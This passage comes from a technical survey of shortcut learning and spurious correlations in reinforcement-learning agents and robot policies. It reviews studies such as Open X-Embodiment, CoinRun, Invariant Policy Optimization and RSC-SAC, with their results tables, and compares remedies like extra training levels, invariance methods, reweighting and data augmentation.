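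Large robot datasets usually combine collections from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. A model can therefore use the camera view to infer which collection an image comes from, and so which tasks are likely. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this in Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million robot episodes. They told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the dataset. All three consistently performed a task found only in another part, picking up a Coke can.

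For two equally large collections with no views or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the link between view and task as

4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each collection has eight equally common views and eight equally common tasks, independent of each other, C is 12 and the strength falls to 0.25.

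In both cases the robot can still identify the collection from the view with certainty. That is enough to determine the task when each collection has only one, but when each has eight, the robot must also use the instruction or the objects to tell them apart. Removing the link between view and task completely requires the collections to share views or tasks.

In simulation, the researchers trained three kinds of model on two collections. Each collection paired its own range of camera positions with its own object positions. They then tested the models with the pairings swapped. More variety within the collections, or less distance between them, generally reduced reliance on the camera position. But variety can also strengthen a shortcut, as one model's success with new pairings fell to zero when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint.

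They found the same problem in a real robot arm running π0. In training, one camera view always appeared with one object and instruction, and a second view always appeared with a different object and instruction. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. Human raters also scored how far it carried out the task associated with the view, and this "shortcut degree" was 0.6. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both views, success rose to 75% and the shortcut degree fell to zero. None of the new demonstrations showed the original objects from the opposite view, so the robot had learned something more general than the missing combinations.

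### Newer robot systems

Results from 2026 vary widely. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% across all the LIBERO-Plus variations. Another model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell from 88.6% to 67.3% when the layout changed and to 9.8% when the camera moved.

Some newer robots run on general reasoning models that look at camera images, plan in words and choose where to move the arm next. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open 27-billion-parameter model this way, using RL in simulation and no demonstrations. It succeeded 74.4% of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with the 96.9% that Cui and colleagues measured for π0.5. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded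 57.4% of the time, while π0.5 succeeded 0.75% of the time.

The standard test therefore ranked the two systems in the wrong order for anyone who wanted a robot that follows new instructions. RL alone probably does not explain the difference, because RIPT-VLA also uses RL and scores almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-Plus table. Tang and colleagues suspect that reasoning in words is particularly important, but their model also differs from π0.5 in size and pretraining, and they did not test these factors separately.

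### Deployed systems

All of these experiments took place in simulators, software test environments or laboratories, and none of the papers traces a failure in a deployed product to a spurious cue. Xing and colleagues call for long-term deployments to see whether unforeseen shortcuts emerge.

Attributing a real failure to a shortcut would be difficult because an investigator would need to know which features occurred together in the training data, and outsiders often cannot inspect that data. Even open data may not be enough. Xing and colleagues had access to Open X-Embodiment and showed that models trained on it take shortcuts, but they did not identify which cues the models had learned from it.

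The investigator would also have to reproduce the failure with only the suspected cue changed, because in ordinary use several things tend to change together. A robot moved to a new building may have a different camera angle, table height and lighting, and its calibration may have drifted during the move. Any of these could lower its success rate, and drifted calibration would not be visible in the images.

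Some shortcuts never draw complaints, such as the needless web searches that left the answer correct. They would show up only as higher costs or slower replies, if anyone noticed. Failures caused by renamed tools should be easier to diagnose, because the error log records the agent's repeated calls to a name the software no longer accepts.

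## Trials of remedies and what they say about the cause

Researchers can also investigate a failure by trying to fix it. More training levels should help an agent that memorised the old ones. An agent that follows a cue found in every level should improve only if researchers hide the cue or break its link with success. A successful remedy is weaker evidence about the cause when it could have worked in several ways, which is often the case.

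### More levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and on an unlimited supply where every episode used a new level. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
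|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

At 8,000 training levels, IMPALA's gap had nearly disappeared, while NatureCNN's was still about 5 points. NatureCNN's gap shrank partly because its training score fell by about 10 points as levels were added. The score probably fell because the network could no longer memorise all the levels. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and the gap did not disappear until the training set reached about 128,000 mazes.

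In CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance closed as agents trained on more levels, as we should expect if they had been memorising levels. But the coin was always at the far right, so the test could not show whether they also relied on its position, as Langosco's agents did even after training on 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random, so agents cannot rely on a fixed coin position. The gap still closed in much the same way. With 100 training levels, average reward was 14.0 in training and 2.2 on the test. With 6,400, it was 11.7 and 11.4. We therefore cannot tell from the closing gap whether agents are using the coin's position.

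Extra training levels help against a cue only if some of them contradict it. If the cue fails in a share ε of all levels, the chance that m training levels include at least one exception is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For example, 1,000 levels have a 63% chance of including one when ε is 0.1%, but no number of levels will include one if ε is zero. A single exception may not be enough, because a network can memorise it, as the maze agents did when a few diamonds subtracted points.

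Cobbe and colleagues also used 500 levels to test several standard ways to reduce overfitting. They penalised large weights, switched off random units during training (dropout), covered parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, rescaled the signals inside the network (batch normalisation) and made the agent's actions more random. All of these improved the test score, and random actions helped most. Combining three of the methods was only slightly better than using one, so the researchers suggest that the methods may address similar causes. None of the methods changes the coin's position, so the higher scores do not show that the agents had become more likely to go for the coin.

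### Choosing levels where the cue fails

If exceptions are rare, a training method can seek them out. An agent's regret in a level is the highest reward any policy could earn there minus the reward the agent earns. Suppose the lamp hangs over a wrong door in 1% of rooms. The lamp-follower averages a reward of 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce it. But its regret in the exceptional rooms is 1, the largest possible, so a method that minimises the worst regret would rule it out.

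*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this argument. Goal misgeneralisation remains possible if training approximately maximises average reward, but not if it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. Regret-based methods did better in the paper's grid worlds, but they did not always find the policy that the theory recommends. They also depend on a level generator that can produce exceptions, such as levels where the coin is not at the end.

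### The invariance principle

Another group of remedies uses differences between training environments to work out which features to trust. These remedies draw on an idea from research on causation, that the probability of an outcome given its direct causes should stay the same when someone changes other parts of the system. A spurious feature's link to the outcome can change, as with the lamp, whose reliability depends on who built the room.

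Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar turned this principle into a training method in *Invariant Policy Optimization* (IPO). They divide the training environments into domains, such as mazes with red keys and mazes with green keys. A function Φ (phi) turns each observation into a representation, and a policy π chooses an action from it. With R^d as the average reward in domain d, the aim is to

maximise Σ_d R^d(π∘Φ), where π ∈ argmax R^d(π̄∘Φ) for every d

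The condition requires one policy to be the best possible use of the representation in every domain at once. A policy that is a compromise, good on average but improvable in one domain, does not qualify. Solving this directly is difficult, so IPO treats it as a game between domains:

1. Each domain gets its own policy, but the agent always acts on the average of all the policies.
2. The domains take turns. On its turn, a domain uses PPO to change its own policy so that the average policy earns more reward in that domain. The other policies stay fixed.
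3. The turns continue, with the aim of reaching a point where no domain can gain by changing its policy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and under certain technical conditions such equilibria correspond to invariant policies.

The full algorithm also updates Φ occasionally. Updating it made little difference in the experiments, so the researchers mostly left the observations unchanged and let the policies learn what to ignore.

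### Coloured keys and irrelevant numbers

In the main illustration, an agent in a 5-by-5 grid had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trained on 48 mazes, half with red keys and half with green, and then played 50 mazes with grey keys. The table shows the average reward over ten random seeds and, for grey keys only, the standard deviation between seeds. Perfect play earns slightly less than 1 because reward falls with the time taken.

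| Method | Red keys (training) | Green keys (training) | Grey keys (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

IPO removed about a third of PPO's loss and gave more consistent results. But with only ten seeds and so much variation under PPO, the difference in the averages could be due to chance. PPO's loss was also moderate, equal to what we would see if the agent still solved about 85% of the mazes at its normal speed and failed the rest.

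It is also unclear whether PPO's agents were relying on a spurious cue. Red and green keys opened doors equally well in training, so colour did not indicate what to do. The game represents colours as numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, and the researchers picked grey because it was furthest from the training colours. The unfamiliar number may have disrupted the network, which would make the failure a case of distraction.

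Their other main experiment better tests whether an agent relies on a correlated feature. It uses the linear-quadratic control problem from Song's study of observational overfitting, where 1,000 of the agent's inputs encode the state differently in each domain. The table gives the cost in new domains, averaged over ten seeds (lower is better). A controller that knew the true state would have a cost of 32.1.

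| Method | 2 training domains | 5 training domains | 10 training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Gradient descent, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO, fixed representation | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

IPO did best at every number of domains shown, and the differences were large compared with the spread between seeds. But extra domains helped every method, and plain gradient descent with five domains did as well as IPO with two. IPO's advantage depended on having many misleading inputs. When Sonar and colleagues reduced them from 1,000 to 100 and used five domains, the two-layer policy had the lowest cost, at 36.3, compared with 38.5 for the better version of IPO.

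### What an invariant policy can guarantee

Sonar and colleagues leave rigorous guarantees for new domains to future work. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) proves some guarantees for a simpler problem, the contextual bandit, where the agent makes one decision per episode. It also shows that if the agent can observe everything that explains how rewards differ between environments, pooling all the training data and maximising average reward is already optimal. Invariance becomes useful when something that affects the reward is hidden from the agent.

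In their example, a hidden quantity U affects the reward, and the agent sees a feature X₁ = γU + noise, where γ (gamma) depends on the environment. In a simplified version, action 0 earns U, action 1 earns −U, and U and the noise are independent bell-curve variables with variance 1. If γ is 1 in training, a positive X₁ makes a positive U more likely, so the agent learns to take action 0 when X₁ is positive and action 1 otherwise. This rule earns 0.56 on average in training but −0.56 in an environment where γ is −1. A policy that ignores X₁ averages 0 in both.

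The lamp-follower lost no reward in training by switching to the sign, but here the agent has to give up some reward to be safe. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that using such a feature can be better in every environment if the environments do not differ too much.

Their theorem has two parts. In every environment, the best invariant policy earns at least as much as any policy that always takes the same action. With stronger assumptions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies, including those that use every feature. The full result, including how to find the policy from data, depends on four assumptions:

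- Some set of observed features has the same relation to reward in every environment.
- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For each environment, there is another with the same distribution of observed features where the unreliable ones carry no information about the hidden variables.
- A stable relation in the data reflects the causal structure, and any relation that is stable across the training environments stays stable in unseen ones.

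The theorem is about worst-case reward. The evidence on regret comes from a simulation in which the researchers told the agent which feature was invariant. They trained policies on 10,000 observations from either two or six environments, then tested them in new environments that differed from the training ones by varying amounts. The worst regret stayed below a limit for the invariant policy, but not for a policy that used both features.

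An agent that wasn't told which features are invariant would have to find them. The researchers' algorithm tests every subset of features to see whether the reward has the same relation to it in all the training environments, then picks the best policy among the subsets that pass. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets. The researchers suggest shortcuts for the search, but a list of measured features is still a much easier starting point than a screen full of pixels.

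### If the training environments never break the cue

These methods need training environments in which the spurious feature already varies. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that identical training environments could not reveal which features are invariant. IPO has the same limitation. If the lamp marks the exit in every training room, walking to the lamp is optimal in every training domain, so the lamp-follower satisfies IPO's condition.

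A partial answer is that the training environments do not have to include anything as extreme as the test. Suppose exit signs are right in 80% of rooms everywhere, while the lamp is right in 95% of one builder's rooms and 90% of another's. An agent that maximises average reward will follow the lamp. Given enough data, a test for stable relations will reject the lamp, because its accuracy differs between builders, and keep the sign. An agent that follows the signs will score about 12 points lower in training than one that follows the lamp, but it will still score 80% in a third builder's rooms, even if the lamp is right in only 10% of them.

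IPO would not necessarily make that choice, because its condition is about actions. Following the lamp is the best action in both builders' rooms, even though the lamp's reliability differs between them, so an agent that follows the lamp would still meet the condition. In either case, somebody has to supply rooms from different builders and record which builder made each one.

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, tried to make the agent produce the variation itself. Their program fits a model of which features affect which others, then picks a suspected link, say from A to B. It rewards the agent for making A high while B stays low. If the agent succeeds, the new data is evidence against the link, and the program fits a better model and repeats the process. In a grid world with keys, chests and a lamp operated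 by a button, this method produced more accurate causal models than data from random play or from an agent trained on the game's own reward. The researchers did not measure whether it also improved the agents' play.

Deliberate experiments can be much more efficient than random exploration. In one of Volodin and colleagues' examples, an agent reaches the revealing state only after n correct choices in a row, so one that chooses between two actions at random gets there about once in 2^n attempts. But an agent can test only what its actions can affect, so it can't test the lamp in the four-door rooms or the position of the coin in CoinRun.

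A designer who knows which features are unreliable can hide them from the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, tests this in a pole-balancing task with eight spurious features added to the four real ones. Standard PPO used both kinds and failed when the correlation changed, while a version that received only the four real features generalised. The result confirms that the extra inputs caused the failure, but it does not isolate the changed correlation as the reason. Unfamiliar values in those inputs could also have disrupted the standard agent, and hiding the inputs removes both problems.

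### Recombining old experience

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues create the missing variation. In their example, a driver who has always seen heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because people are more active by day, may be unprepared for a busy night. The researchers built eight tasks around correlations like this, four in a driving simulator and four with a robot arm. In half the tasks, the correlation links something relevant to something irrelevant, such as traffic and brightness, and in the other half it links two relevant things, such as the positions of a door and its handle.

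They compared their method, RSC-SAC, with the standard RL algorithm SAC and with six other methods meant to make agents more robust. The table shows average reward, scaled so that SAC scores 1 on each task before the correlation changes.

| Task | SAC, after | Best of the six others, after | RSC-SAC, before | RSC-SAC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
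| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

SAC's loss ranged from 19% to 92%, so the harm from a broken correlation depends heavily on the task. Averaged over all eight tasks, standard SAC scored 0.40 after the change and RSC-SAC scored 0.91. The other six methods averaged between about 0.25 and 0.39, all below standard SAC.

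Three of the six methods train agents to cope with small random or adversarial changes to the states they normally encounter. This does not address the problem, since slightly altering the brightness of a daytime scene never produces a busy night. The researchers also prove that, in specially constructed cases, the best policy under this kind of training can earn at least T/8 less reward than theirs over T steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Some of the other low scores occurred because the agent had not learned the original task. DBC, which is designed to learn invariant features, scored only 0.01 on Door and 0.12 on Stack before anything changed.

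RSC-SAC makes new states by swapping values between old ones. It picks one feature i of a state s_t at random and looks through a batch of stored states for the state s_k that maximises

(difference in feature i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other features)

It then copies feature i from s_k into s_t. For a busy daytime scene, the search might find the night scene most similar in other respects, and copying its brightness would turn the original into a busy night scene. Because the agent never experienced this situation, a learned model predicts the reward and the next state. The model includes a map of which features affect which others, with a penalty on each link to remove unnecessary ones. The agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

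Each part of the method contributed. On the Behavior task, the score after the change fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the map, to 0.41 without the model's predictions and to 0.66 without the swapping procedure. Penalising unnecessary inputs in plain SAC helped when the correlated feature was irrelevant, but not when both features mattered. RSC-SAC worked well when 20% to 70% of the data was altered. When only 1% was altered it gained no robustness, and above 80% it did badly even before the change.

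RSC-SAC's results support the researchers' diagnosis. The method did very well when a correlation broke, but when the researchers added strong random noise to the Lift task, it scored 0.44, no better than SAC's 0.46. If RSC-SAC worked simply by making the agent more tolerant of strange input, it should have helped with the noise too.

The method can be used without identifying the spurious feature, because it swaps all of the features. It assumes that features can be recombined freely, though Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap sometimes breaks a real causal relation. It also needs a state already divided into meaningful quantities. They tested it only on short lists of numbers. In images, copying a single pixel from one to another would not change the scene from day to night.

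### Reweighting and altering images

*Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for images that changes how much each training example counts. The method trains a classifier to tell which environment an image came from, then uses a saliency map of the classifier to find the features that differ between environments. It then weights the examples to reduce the correlation between those features and everything else. In one illustration, the sampled images showed a simulated walker fallen over four times with one background and twice with another. After reweighting, each background had the equivalent of about three falls.

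Across five control tasks with unseen backgrounds, the reweighting method had the highest total reward, at 3,930, compared with 3,735 for the next best method and 3,092 for domain randomisation, which varies the training environments at random. When the robots' physical parameters went beyond the training range, the totals were 2,253, 1,858 and 1,470, in the same order. DBC did worse than domain randomisation in both tests. Like the invariance methods, however, reweighting needs several different training environments. It also cannot create a combination that never occurred, so if no training image shows the lamp over a wrong door, there is no example to give more weight.

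Data augmentation alters the training images. In *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (2024), Song, Choi and colleagues looked for observational overfitting in agents controlling a simulated running cheetah. The ground moves across the screen as the cheetah runs, and saliency maps suggested that agents attended more to the ground than to the animal. Their method, SimGRL, blends a photograph into the training images and slides it in a random direction from frame to frame, so that the background's movement no longer matches the cheetah's. It also processes each frame separately before combining them, because agents had tended to look for objects in the same place in every frame.

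The benchmark has an easy version, which keeps the ground and adds a video behind it, and a hard version, where video replaces everything except the robot. On the cheetah task, SVEA, the method SimGRL builds on, scored 251 in the easy version and 112 in the hard one, while SimGRL scored 317 and 301. Across all six tasks in the hard version, SimGRL averaged 750 and SVEA averaged 410.

We would expect these results if the ground had been acting as a cue. But the hard version also fills the screen with unfamiliar moving images, and SimGRL's training images resemble them, so the method may have helped only by making such scenes familiar. Such augmentation also protects only against cues the designer has thought of. For example, sliding photographs over CoinRun would still leave the coin at the end of the level.

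The results of Policy Contrastive Decoding, a remedy for robots, are similarly hard to interpret. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two robot policies lost less performance with the method when the layout, brightness, surrounding objects or table texture changed. The method also improved performance in general, and in 4 of 10 changed settings the robots did better than in the original scenes. An improvement that large suggests that the method did more than remove the harm from a broken correlation.

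Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of the winning method, who also had to run some of the rival methods themselves. As precautions, *VIGOR* (2026) leaves out methods whose published scores its authors could not roughly reproduce, and includes general-purpose agents with no special protection against visual changes. One of these is the algorithm that VIGOR extends, so readers can see how much the new parts add.

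### Recognition and decision

A remedy is easier to choose if we know which part of the agent is at fault. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into an encoder, which turns the image into a shorter list of features, and a decision part, which turns those features into an action. They then measure three scores in the test environment:

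- A is the score of the original agent.
- B is the score after freezing the encoder and retraining only the decision part in the test environment.
- C is the score after training the whole agent there.

The decision regret is B − A, the improvement that better decisions could achieve with the existing features. The recognition regret is C − B, the further improvement that those features rule out because the encoder has discarded information the agent needs. If an encoder passes on only the lamp's position, no decision part can find the exit in the test rooms, so recognition regret is high. If the encoder also passes on the sign, retraining the decision part is enough.

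The researchers tested this in small mazes with a locked door in one of three places. In training, the door and its key were red in the north, green in the centre and blue in the south, but in the test they were always grey. The researchers also used a version of Pong that plays out identically every time, with an added bar showing how many frames had passed. In the test, the game began at a slightly different point, but the bar still started from zero. The table gives regrets on a scale with a maximum of about 1.

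| Test | What the agent could see | Total | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, grey doors | Everything | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze, grey doors | Everything, recoloured grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maze, grey doors | Colour, with false doors hiding the real one | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Pong, new starting points | Everything | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pong, new starting points | Everything except the frame bar | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
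| Pong, new starting points | Only the frame bar | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Hiding the frame bar removed almost all of the failure in Pong, whereas blacking out the scoreboard in Sonic had helped only slightly. In this version of Pong, the rules and appearance stayed the same and only how the bar related to the game changed. An agent that could see the whole screen had therefore come to depend on the bar as a timer, even though the ball and paddles were also visible.

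The Pong result also shows that high decision regret can mean either reliance on a spurious cue or distraction by irrelevant features. Hüyük and colleagues associate spurious features with high recognition regret and irrelevant ones with high decision regret, but the agent that could see everything depended on the spurious bar and had almost no recognition regret. Its encoder had kept the information about the ball, and its decision part used the bar anyway. The maze test has the same ambiguity because grey doors were new to the agents. Putting a red door in the south would have shown whether they went where red had indicated in training.

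One common remedy is to reduce the encoder's capacity, in the hope that it will keep only relevant information. The researchers tried this in the mazes by reducing the encoder's output from 64 channels. Decision regret fell, but total regret did not improve. With fewer than about 16 channels, recognition regret rose sharply because the encoder kept the door's colour and lost its position. Either feature had been enough to solve every training maze, so the reward did not favour keeping one over the other.
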